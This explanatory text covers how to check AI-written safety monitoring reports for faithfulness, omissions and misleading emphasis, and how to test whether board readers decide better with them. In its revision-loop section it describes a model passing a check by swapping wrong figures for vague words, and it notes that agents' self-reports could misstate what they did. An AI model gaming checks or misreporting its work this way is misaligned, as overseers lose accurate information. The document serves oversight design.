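The must-report list from the section on computing facts has six items: the overall flag rate with its limit, the rate for each language group, the estimated number of confirmable flags, the number of unscanned conversations, the audit's result and size, and the last detector test. The draft contains none of them in full, so coverage is 0%. It entirely omits the outage and the rise in non-English flags, which matter most to the board this month.

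Whoever checks the draft against the must-report list has to decide whether partial mentions count. This draft mentions the audit but not its size, and the limit but not the rate. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system that looks for missing facts in hospital summaries, grades each fact as absent, indirectly reflected or directly stated. Only directly stated facts should count for a must-report list, because a non-expert can't work out a figure from a hint.

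Correcting only the false claims would not be enough. The team could write "Flags rose by 56%. An audit of 3,000 conversations found no severe case. The overall flag rate stayed below its limit." This version is 100% faithful, but it covers only the audit, and the board would still know nothing about the other languages. A version that passes both checks is:

> The detector flagged 25 of every 10,000 conversations in November, up from 20 in October. The escalation limit is 30 and applies only to this overall rate. The whole increase came from conversations in languages other than English, where the rate rose from 20 to 75 per 10,000. The English rate stayed at about 19. The record does not show the cause. Based on 200 flags that staff reviewed, about 310 (240 to 390) of the month's 1,250 flags were correct. Staff also read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and found no severe case, but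 an audit of this size could miss a rate of up to 10 in 10,000. These figures exclude about 77,000 conversations (13%) that the detector did not scan because the logging software failed for four days. In the last detector test, in August, an earlier version found 80 of 100 planted unsafe cases.

The correction is several times as long as the draft. Someone who wants a shorter text should shorten the must-report list in advance.

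### Checks that a program can run

For numbers and simple comparisons, a program can do the recomputing. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, tested this on statements with words like "all", "no" and "most". These words have exact definitions. If *R* is the group under discussion and *S* is the set of things with some property, then

$$\text{most}(R,S) \iff |R \cap S| > \tfrac{1}{2}|R|$$

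which means that more than half of the group has the property. In the invented record, *R* could be the 200 reviewed flags and *S* the false alarms. Reviewers rejected 150, which is more than 100, so "most of the reviewed flags were false alarms" is true. Extending this to all 1,250 flags takes more than counting, because it depends on the reviewed flags being a random sample.

In one study, four open models each wrote 20 statements about each of 100 artificial tables. Each model then wrote a short Python program to check each of its statements. It saw only the table's column names, so it couldn't build the answer into the program. People also judged the statements for 30 tables per model, 2,400 statements in all, and agreed with the programs on 91.2%. Agreement ranged from 79.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 97.5% for GPT-OSS 120B.

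Of the 211 disagreements, 172 were true statements that a program had marked false. Eida and colleagues conclude that the automatic scores are conservative, and the scores do understate the overall share of true statements. But most statements were true, so the programs had more chances to make this kind of mistake. The paper's percentages imply that the programs rejected about 9% of the true statements and accepted about 8% of the false ones. The rate of accepting false statements matters more to an overseer. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, wrote 32 of the 39 false statements that the programs accepted. The programs accepted only seven of about 215 false statements from the other three models.

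Some of the programs misinterpreted the wording, for example by treating "most" as "all" and rejecting a statement because of a single exception. A program with this fault would reject the true statement about the reviewed flags, because 50 of them were confirmed. At least eight programs found no violations and still returned "false".

The tables had only 15 rows. Each model also checked its own statements, so a model that misunderstood a word could make the same mistake in both the statement and the check. A monitoring team can avoid much of this risk because it makes the same kinds of claims every month, so an engineer can read each checking program once, approve it and reuse it. This works best if the text follows fixed style rules, since a program can test "rose from 20 to 75 per 10,000" but not "rose alarmingly".

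### Language models as judges

Free-form explanations are harder to check with fixed programs, so many teams ask a language model to judge them instead. *TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) compared how well six models write and judge explanations of time series. It used 500 artificial series with features such as a sudden spike or a change in the average. Each came with a correct explanation, a partly correct one with numbers up to 15% off, and a wrong one. The models had to write their own explanation, choose the best of the three, and grade single explanations as correct, partly correct or wrong.

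*Share of tasks that each model got right in TSQueryBench*

| Model | Writing | Choosing the best of three | Grading one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 38% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13% | 56% | 47% |
| Random guessing | – | 33% | 33% |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models judge such explanations much more reliably than they write them. Most of the models do show this gap, but the comparison makes them look better at judging than they are, because guessing gets a third of the judging tasks right and practically none of the writing tasks. Claude 3 Haiku barely beat guessing when it graded single explanations, and Llama did worse. Even the best model got more than a quarter of the grades wrong, too many to call it reliable.

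Grading single texts is also the task closest to a monthly check, since the team usually has one draft and no correct version to compare it with. The models were small or fairly old, and current ones would probably do better. Still, a program can always catch a number that is 10% off. A model's judgement is more useful for claims that a program can't test, such as whether anything in the record supports "the service coped well".

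### Sending errors back for revision

A check can also be part of the writing process. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built a loop for texts that explain a prediction, for example why a program expects a student to pass an exam. The facts come from a table that lists how strongly each feature, such as past failures, raised or lowered the prediction. The loop works like this:

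1. A narrator model writes about the four most important features.
2. An evaluator model reads the text and extracts each feature's rank, direction and value.
3. A simple rule compares these with the table and lists the errors.
4. The narrator revises the text, and the check starts again.

In some versions, a critic also explains how to correct each error. However, extra reviewers do not always improve the narratives. The researchers tested 100 narratives from the worst of four runs, to leave room for improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no critic, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. With a model as critic, it fell only to 9. When the researchers added another model to improve the flow of the text, the order of importance became less accurate in four of the five datasets.

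The loop's score counts a feature's value as correct if the text doesn't state it, so a narrator could "fix" a wrong number by replacing it with "many" or "some". He and Martens accept this because their explanations don't need every value, but it is a problem for monitoring. For the benefits assistant, a model could replace a wrong non-English flag rate with "higher" and pass. Any such loop should repeat the coverage check after each revision.

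The evaluator also misread some texts and reported errors that weren't there. Having five models extract the facts and taking the majority answer improved results for four of the five models. Overlooking a real error is more dangerous, but the researchers did not examine such cases because finding them by hand would have taken too long. They cite an earlier test that found none, but the true number of unfaithful narratives could still be somewhat higher than three.

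### Having people mark the errors

To test an automatic check, a team needs texts in which people have already marked the errors. In Thomson and Reiter's procedure for producing these, three people separately mark every error in a text, correct it and assign it to one of six categories, and the researchers combine the results by majority vote. The categories are easy to apply to a monitoring report.

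*Six kinds of error, with examples from the benefits assistant*

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Incorrect number | "The detector missed about 7,700 conversations" |
| Incorrect name | "The last detector test was in October" |
| Incorrect word | "The non-English flag rate fell" |
| Context error | "There were 1,250 flags. Reviewers rejected 150", which implies that they upheld the rest |
| Not checkable | "Users were satisfied with the answers" |
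| Other | Any error that fits nowhere else |

In a test on 21 computer-written basketball reports, annotators found 418 errors, about 20 per report. The programs that wrote them date from 2017 to 2020, so the error count is out of date, but the test's findings about checking are still relevant. An automatic measure that researchers commonly used found only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names, and it could not detect the other categories of error. Programs had earlier scored above 90% on this measure.

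Human checkers also miss errors. When the annotators disagreed, usually one of them had not marked something, and in most of these cases there was an error. All three agreed on 124 of the 184 number errors but only 29 of the 80 wrong words. Words like "strong" and "led" are therefore harder to check than figures, which is another reason for strict style rules.

The procedure cost about $30 per text and took half an hour of a researcher's time. A board that receives one report a month could easily afford that, but it would be expensive for thousands of reports. It makes sense for people to mark the errors in 20 or 30 past reports, then run the automatic checks on the same reports to see which errors the checks miss. Thomson and Reiter suggest that medical reports that support decisions would need fewer than one error per thousand texts. Finding no errors in 30 reports would not show that a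 system meets that standard, because by the rule of three, up to about one report in ten could still contain errors.

### Tracing claims to an agent's log

If an agent has read the monitoring files and reports on its own work, each claim needs a link to the log of what the agent did, which can be very long. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that organises such a log for a reviewer. It cuts the log into numbered pieces of evidence, groups each request with the resulting actions and responses, and sorts these groups by task. This step uses no language model, so the same log always gives the same result. A language model then reads the organised log and points out decisions that a person should verify, citing the evidence by number.

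One test used 100 real programming sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did. The reviewing model saw only what happened before the objection. GPT-5.6 Sol cited at least one relevant piece of evidence in 55% of the sessions with the plain log and 61% with the organised log. All eight models did better with the organised log, by 3 to 12 percentage points.

Even so, the best models found none of the right evidence in almost four sessions out of ten. Longer sessions were harder. With plain logs, three of the models had an average success rate of 66.7% in the shortest third of sessions and 42.2% in the longest third. Organising the logs raised the rate for the longest sessions by about 11 points.

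These were programming sessions, and nobody has shown that the method works as well for monitoring reports. The numbered evidence is still worth copying. If the agent has to cite the log entry for each of the "26 daily logs" it claims to have read, a simple program can count the entries, provided the agent can't alter the log.

### Four safeguards in the flood system

A summary is easier to check if the system that writes it limits what can go wrong. Larsen and colleagues, whose flood reports included an invented damage claim, describe four safeguards but have built only the first.

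*Safeguards for the flood reports*

| Safeguard | How it works | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted input | The model receives only the structured flood records and no other documents | Built |
| Field-level citation | The model names the source field for each numerical claim | Proposed |
| Constrained output | The software allows only words and values that fit a fixed format | Proposed |
| Refusal on missing data | The software doesn't request a report if required fields are empty or values are implausible | Proposed |

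Restricting the input isn't enough, because the insurer's report predicted a "total-loss" even with that safeguard. Field-level citations would help a checker with the second step of the procedure, but the current proposal requires them only for numbers. Neither "total-loss" nor the government report's "actions assigned" contains a number, so both would pass without a citation. Every factual claim should require a citation, and a program should confirm that the cited field exists and contains the stated value.

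According to Larsen and colleagues, constrained output would eliminate invented fields. This holds for expected losses if the format has no field for them. However, the model could still put a wrong number in a permitted field or an invented cause in a free-text field, because the format does not ensure that the content is accurate.

Refusing to write a summary is sensible if the flood detector delivered no data at all. For the benefits assistant, refusing could leave the board without a report just when it needs one, after a failure like that of the logging software in November. It would be better to mark the affected item "not measured" and send the rest.

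### Omission and emphasis

Most automatic checks start from the text and look for support in the data, so they have nothing to check when the text omits a fact. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how much this matters for clinical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean version and a version containing a single error, which was a missing, added or altered fact.

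One study tested eight versions of a language-model judge on consultation notes. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges rated the faulty note below its clean version in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Asking the judge whether the note was complete made it flag more notes with omissions, but also more error-free notes. It helped to list the facts from the consultation first and then check whether each one appeared in the note.

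*How well different checks found notes with a missing fact*

| Method | Faulty notes flagged | Perfect notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question about accuracy and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Average of eight scores for accuracy and completeness | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List of facts, with a separate check for each | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| The same procedure in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

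Even the better methods missed most of the omissions. The lead author works for a company that sells automatic evaluation, but the company's own judge also did poorly on omissions, so the result does little to promote its product.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) found a similar weakness in a simpler task, where models had to identify removed text. They did worse when less was missing, which is discouraging because a summary may omit only one crucial fact. They did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. A report template can do the same by reserving a labelled line for every required item. A missing item then leaves an empty line, which a very simple program can detect.

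A must-report list should also make the task easier than it was for Fox and colleagues, whose methods first had to identify which of dozens of facts in a conversation mattered. The benefits assistant's list has six items, all known in advance. *OmitEHR* instead learns what belongs in a summary from clinicians' past summaries. This would be risky for monitoring, because a model trained on old board reports would learn to omit whatever earlier teams had omitted.

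If the wording varies too much for simple matching, a method from *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) might help. It changes one fact in the source, for example from 77,000 unscanned conversations to 12,000, and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. A large drop suggests that the summary includes the fact. The researchers tested this on only 80 pairs of summaries and warn that the result depends on wording and is not a probability of coverage.

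Neither score measures emphasis. If the corrected text opened with the audit and mentioned the non-English rise in its last sentence, both scores would still be 100%. A program can catch the most obvious cases by checking that the top-ranked fact appears in the first two or three sentences and that words like "only" and "slight" don't appear next to a figure. But it can't detect whether a technically complete paragraph makes a board member think nothing needs attention.

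### When a person must sign off

Because of these gaps, somebody who knows the data should approve every report that could lead to a decision about the service. For one board report a month, there is no good reason to skip this. Thomson and Reiter needed 20 to 30 minutes to check a text of about 290 words. An organisation that produces thousands of reports can't do this for all of them, and could require approval only in these cases:

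- The text gives a cause, a judgement or a recommendation.
- A claim is not checkable, but the writer wants to keep it.
- A must-report item has no data.
- A figure is close to its limit or has crossed it.
- The template, the language model or the detector has changed since someone last tested it.

The November report would need approval because of the detector alone.

A reviewer's signature gives little assurance if the reviewer has only read the summary. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Unlike the language-model judges, the physicians found omissions about as often as false statements, so human review may help most with omissions, where the automatic checks are weakest. The task differed from checking a monitoring report, and the physicians may have had less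 help than a reviewer could get.

The person who signs should therefore receive the table of claims with their fields and verdicts, the list of missing items and access to the record. Ideally, the figures do not measure this person's own performance. The organisation can also test the review by occasionally planting an error in a draft. Thomson and Reiter screened their annotators similarly, giving them a text with known errors and accepting only those who found at least 70% of the errors. If the reviewer regularly misses a planted error about the non-English flag rate, the board shouldn't treat the signature as evidence that the report is right.

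## Testing whether readers understand and decide better

A summary that passes all these checks is accurate and complete, but readers may still misunderstand it or make a poor decision. The only way to find out is to test it on people. Such tests can measure four outcomes, and researchers sometimes treat one as evidence for another.

*Four outcomes of reading the November report*

| Outcome | What a tester could ask a board member | Why it is not enough |
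|---|---|---|
| Liking the report | "Would you like to receive this every month?" | People can like a text that is wrong |
| Feeling informed | "How well do you understand the assistant's performance?" | People can feel sure and be mistaken |
| Understanding | "Which language group's flag rate rose?" | Readers may know the facts but not what to do about them |
| Deciding well | "Which of these actions should the board take?" | Somebody first has to establish which actions are right |

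Researchers can check readers' understanding and decisions against correct answers, but not their opinions of a summary. Opinions are much easier to collect, which probably explains why research relies mostly on them. In *Task-Based Evaluation of NLG Systems*, Reiter (2011) writes that experts usually regard measuring how well people perform a task as the gold standard for testing generated text. In *We should evaluate real-world impact!*, Reiter (2023) still found that researchers very rarely measured a system's effect on real users.

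Even a trial in a real workplace may measure only opinions. In *Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care*, Hunter, Freer and colleagues spent two months on a hospital ward testing the program that writes shift summaries for nurses. According to Reiter's lecture slides, they evaluated it by asking the nurses what they thought of the texts. In *Development of a Web-Based Oxygenation Dashboard for Preterm Neonates*, clinicians found the dashboard valuable, but in most cases it did not change the treatment they chose. The original treatment may have been right, so the dashboard could still be useful, but asking the clinicians for their opinions would not have revealed how often their treatment choices stayed the same.

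### Decisions in neonatal intensive care

The best experiments on decisions come from the neonatal intensive care unit in Edinburgh. In *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, Law, Freer and colleagues (2005) showed 40 doctors and nurses medical scenarios based on about 40 minutes of patient data. Half the scenarios were shown as graphs and half as text, in which two human experts described the data without interpreting them. For each scenario, the staff chose from 18 possible actions, such as adjusting the oxygen supply.

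The hospital staff chose more of the appropriate actions when they read text than when they looked at graphs, and took no longer to do so. But most of them preferred the graphs, so if the hospital had chosen a format by asking staff which they liked, it would have picked the one that led to worse decisions.

The human texts were impractical for daily use because some took several hours to write. *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data* (Portet, Reiter and colleagues, 2009) describes BT-45, a rule-based program that summarises about 45 minutes of data. BT-45 is the prototype mentioned in the section on computing facts, which left gaps when reporting a baby's oxygen level.

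van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, compared BT-45's texts with human texts and graphs. They tested 35 doctors and nurses on 24 scenarios, eight in each format, and rotated the formats so that each scenario appeared as a graph for some people and as text for others. Participants had three minutes per scenario and did not know that a computer had written some of the texts. Their score for each scenario was

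$$\frac{\text{appropriate actions chosen}}{\text{all appropriate actions}} - \frac{\text{inappropriate actions chosen}}{\text{all inappropriate actions}}$$

Someone who chose one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones scored 1/2 − 2/13, or 0.35. The average score was 0.39 with text written by people, 0.34 with computer-generated text and 0.33 with graphs.

Human text did significantly better than computer text or graphs in direct comparisons, although the overall test of all three formats was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The researchers conclude that computer text was at least as good as graphs. This is a little too strong, because an experiment with 35 people could easily miss a modest difference in either direction.

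The human texts may also have had an unfair advantage, because the three clinicians who wrote them had decided in advance which actions were appropriate. Even if they tried to be neutral, they may have emphasised the facts that pointed to those actions.

### Why the computer text fell short

*The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, by Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, compares scores across eight kinds of scenario. BT-45 did about as well as the human writers on five kinds and much worse on the other three.

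*Average decision scores by the main action a scenario required*

| Main action | Human text | Computer text |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage the baby's temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Clear the airway by suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Adjust the ventilator | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Adjust the airway pressure | 0.37 | 0.37 |
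| Remove the breathing tube | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Each row covers only three scenarios, so the small differences mean little. The three large differences have plausible explanations, all of which apply to AI monitoring.

BT-45 selected events by medical importance and gave a low rank to readings it classified as sensor faults. This was sensible when the baby needed treatment, but it hid the problem when staff needed to fix a sensor. A program that ranks facts by the danger they indicate could leave out November's logging failure in the same way, because the failure itself harmed nobody.

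The temperature scenarios went badly because BT-45 described each measurement separately. A human writer reported in one sentence that a baby was warm at the core while its toe temperature drifted down, but BT-45 gave the core temperature in one paragraph and the fall in toe temperature in the next. Across all the scenarios, 18 of BT-45's paragraphs mentioned only one of the two temperatures, compared with three in the human texts. A November summary would have the same problem if it reported the overall flag rate on one page and the non-English rate on another.

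In the scenarios that needed no action, the program did not summarise the uneventful period well. A board also needs to recognise a month when it can safely leave the system alone, and a list of small changes makes that harder.

Two discourse analysts examined the texts and found that the human ones linked related events into a story, while BT-45's did not and also lacked a conclusion. The human texts also tended to be longer, so extra information may explain some of their advantage.

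Evaluating reports by comparing them with an expert's version may also be misleading. The human and computer texts mostly mentioned different events, with an average similarity of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and computer texts that were more similar to the human ones did not come significantly closer to them in decision scores.

Despite these results, there is still no clear case for using computer-written summaries in hospitals. *Association of Data Integration Technologies With Intensive Care Clinician Performance*, a review of 20 studies, concludes from two of them that such summaries did not lead to better decisions than graphs of data over time.

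### Decisions with uncertain forecasts

Hospital staff are experts in their field, unlike most overseers of AI systems. Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser (2016), in *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information*, tested 442 members of the public recruited through social media. In a game, participants used rain and temperature forecasts for two places to decide where to send an ice-cream seller, and stated how confident they were. The game then drew the weather at random from the forecast probabilities and paid players according to their choice and confidence, so they lost money if they were confident and wrong.

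*Average results in the weather game*

| Forecast format | Winnings, all players | Confidence, all players | Winnings, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 81.15 | 78.5% | 60.83 |
| Text | 101.33 | 66.0% | 113.86 |
| Graphs and text | 117.51 | 83.7% | 118.41 |

Players who saw graphs with text won 45% more than those who saw only graphs, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The 25% advantage of text alone is weaker evidence, because the paper gives no significance test for it. Text alone and the combination did not differ significantly.

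Players who read only text were the least confident, yet on average they won more than the graph readers. This is the same mismatch as in Edinburgh, where staff preferred the less helpful format. But the winnings also depended on confidence, so rather than making better choices, the text readers may have won more partly because they bet more cautiously.

Men did about equally well with every format, and Gkatzia and colleagues suggest that women account for most of the overall benefit. However, they report no test of whether the effect of text differed between men and women by more than chance, so this evidence does not justify tailoring reports by gender. The result for all readers is a better guide, and it favours giving them text with a chart.

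Two sets of rules produced the forecasts. For a 30% chance of rain, one set added a probability phrase ("possible - less likely than not"), while the other imitated television forecasters and wrote "Mainly dry with sunny spells". Winnings did not differ significantly between the two. Vague wording may still be harmful in a monitoring summary, since a board would want to know about a 30% chance of a serious fault.

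### Newer systems and the feeling of being informed

The programs in these experiments are between ten and twenty years old and followed hand-written rules. Current language models write much more connected prose and would probably avoid BT-45's disjointed style. But BT-45's worst result came from leaving out sensor faults, and a model that writes well can still leave out an important fact.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested explanations that GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, wrote for seven technical charts. The charts show why an AI system made a prediction, for example which of a patient's characteristics raised an estimated risk of death. They recruited 128 people online, none with a doctorate. Each person rated every chart with and without its explanation, in random order.

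On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 when participants saw the explanation, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Only 75 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but their results were almost the same. People who rarely used such charts gained the most, which is encouraging for non-expert readers.

However, the researchers did not ask factual questions about the charts or include wrong explanations to see whether trust would fall. The experiment therefore shows only that people felt better informed.

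The prompt may also have raised trust directly, because it included instructions to end with how the chart helps users and to include any known improvements in accuracy. For a chart highlighting a suspected defect on a circuit board, the model wrote that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which participants could not have learned from the chart itself. This example was among those with the largest gains in trust. A monitoring report could raise board members' trust in the same way if its template requires a description of the system's benefits.

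People who felt they understood more also tended to trust more, and in the researchers' analysis this feeling of understanding accounts for almost the entire gain in trust. The researchers acknowledge that the cause may be real understanding or only an illusion of it. The ratings cannot distinguish between these, since a persuasive text could raise both felt understanding and trust.

Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance, even though those pages had several extra paragraphs. They may have skimmed the text or spent less time on the chart. If they spent less time on the chart, adding a summary to a table could similarly make board members look at the table less carefully.

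Emmerson and colleagues' survey on the Systemic Risk Index, the dashboard that grades AI models for safety, is smaller but has better questions about limits. They recruited 21 people who were easy to reach, let them explore the dashboard freely and asked them to rate 13 statements from 1 to 5.

*Participants who gave a rating of 4 or 5, out of 21*

| Statement concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| What the score represents | 20 |
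| Whether a higher score is better or worse | 20 |
| Where to find sources, methods and limitations | 15 |
| How the dashboard treats missing data | 12 |
| Whether a total score is enough to call an organisation safe | 12 |
| What the score does not represent | 10 |

Almost everyone (20 people) felt they understood the score, but only about half (10) felt they knew what it did not represent. This is dangerous for an overseer, because someone who understands a grade of B+ but not its limits may take it as proof of safety. Nobody checked whether the 20 were right about the score's meaning or whether the 10 could name a single limitation, so actual understanding could be better or worse than these figures suggest. The sample is also small, so the share of similar people who feel they know the limits could be anywhere from about 28% to 68%.

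### Over-reliance on fluent text

The main risk of a summary that makes readers feel informed is over-reliance, which means accepting wrong information because its source seems trustworthy. Medical training does not prevent this, since the physicians in the previous section missed most of the planted errors in AI-drafted messages.

Truss and colleagues cite two other studies of how people respond to explanations of AI advice. In one, a wrong explanation led people to adopt faulty reasoning even though the advice was correct, and they kept using that reasoning after the AI system was gone. In the other, people with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted trust in explanations that contained numbers. This is a particular concern for monitoring reports, which consist mostly of numbers.

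Explanations can also help. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, in which explanations improved people's performance on average. In a recent radiology experiment, participants made more accurate diagnoses with text explanations from language models than without a model. But an average improvement can hide over-reliance, because people who always believe a text that is usually right will do well on average and still fail whenever it is wrong.

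None of these experiments tested generated summaries of AI safety telemetry or recruited board members, regulators or ministers who oversee an AI system. The results for nurses and ice-cream sellers suggest what to test, but an organisation has to test its own reports to know whether they work.

### A test that an organisation could run

Suppose the benefits agency has monitoring records for 16 past months. By now, engineers have investigated them and know what was wrong in each month, if anything. The agency could test four formats: a table, a chart, a written summary, and the summary with the table. The test would work like this:

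1. People who know the system, but did not write the summaries, list the appropriate and harmful decisions for each month. They use only what the agency could have known at the time, because a sensible decision can turn out badly.
2. The agency divides the months into four sets of four. In each set, two months required action and two did not.
3. Someone plants a fault in one month of each kind, so that half the material is correct.
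4. A computer randomly assigns readers to four groups, and each group receives the sets in different formats.
5. For each month, readers choose actions from a list and state how confident they are. They then note anything they would question before acting on the material.
6. Finally, they answer factual questions and say which format they liked.

*Which format each group receives*

| Group | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
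|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Table | Chart | Summary | Summary and table |
| B | Chart | Summary | Summary and table | Table |
| C | Summary | Summary and table | Table | Chart |
| D | Summary and table | Table | Chart | Summary |

With this rotation, every reader tries all the formats but never sees the same month twice. A format cannot score better just because its readers were more capable or its months were easier. At three minutes per month, the decisions take 48 minutes. Readers make them before answering the factual questions, because a question like "Which language group's flag rate rose?" would reveal what to look for.

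The planted faults should be ones that every format can contain, such as a missing language group, an outage recorded as zero flags or a rate that doesn't match its counts. Only the text can contain an invented cause, so the agency should analyse that fault separately. Where readers receive both the summary and the table, the fault should be in the summary alone. Readers can then catch it by comparing the two, and the agency can count how many do. All readers should know beforehand that the material is for a test, and learn about the planted faults afterwards.

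The neonatal score works well for scoring readers' decisions. For November, the appropriate actions might be to order a review of the non-English flags and a test of the current detector. Harmful actions might be to offer the assistant in more languages, raise the escalation limit or switch the whole service off. A reader who orders the review but also raises the limit would score 1/2 − 1/3, or 0.17. One who ticks everything would score 1 − 1, or 0. Law and colleagues counted only the appropriate actions, so ticking everything would have earned full marks. When van der Meulen and colleagues rescored those data with the stricter formula, text still did better than graphs.

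The score for noticing faults needs a similar correction, because a reader who questions every report will catch every planted fault. The agency can take the share of faulty reports that a reader caught and subtract the share of correct reports that the reader wrongly questioned. A reader who catches the fault in six of eight faulty monthly reports but also questions two of the eight correct ones scores 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.50.

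### How many readers, and what the result would mean

For a comparison of two formats, the approximate number of readers is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

In this formula, *d* is the difference in average score that the agency wants to detect, and *s*, the standard deviation, measures how much that difference varies from reader to reader. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the neonatal experiment, readers scored 0.06 higher with human-written text than with graphs, and the published statistics imply that *s* was about 0.16. Detecting the same difference again would take about 56 readers. The agency's test would probably need more, possibly twice as many, because each reader sees only four months per format instead of eight scenarios.

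No board has that many members. With 12 readers and the same *s*, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.13 or more, which is more than twice the advantage of the human texts in Edinburgh. The agency could recruit directors from other public bodies or run the test jointly with similar agencies. Its own engineers would be easier to find but unsuitable, because they already know how to interpret a flag rate. A small test can still reveal a serious problem. If 10 out of 12 directors read "below the limit" as "safe in every language", the agency should change the sentence without waiting for a larger sample.

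The agency should report the results for correct and faulty months separately. Suppose people with only the table decide well in 60% of months, whether or not there is a fault. With the summary, they decide well in 80% of the correct months but only 20% of the faulty ones. If a share *f* of real summaries is faulty, the summary's overall success rate is

$$0.8(1-f) + 0.2f = 0.8 - 0.6f$$

This is above 60% as long as fewer than one in three summaries is faulty. On that basis, the agency should use the summary, provided the faults are spread evenly. If they occur mainly in months with outages or new detector versions, when decisions matter most, even a few faults could outweigh the benefit.

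Real boards also discuss what they read. If each of eight members had an independent 20% chance of noticing a fault, at least one would notice it 83% of the time. But their chances probably aren't independent, because they all read the same text and may defer to the chair. The agency could therefore repeat part of the test with small groups and compare their decisions with those of individuals.

Reiter argues that researchers may need to emphasize real-world context more, even though laboratory tests give them more control. After the test, the agency could use the best format in real board meetings, without planted faults. Before each meeting, an engineer with access to the full record would write down which decisions the data justify, and the agency would later compare these with the decisions in the minutes. A few meetings a year are far too few for statistics, but they could reveal problems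 that a test with a list of actions cannot, such as a board that understands the report but never discusses it.
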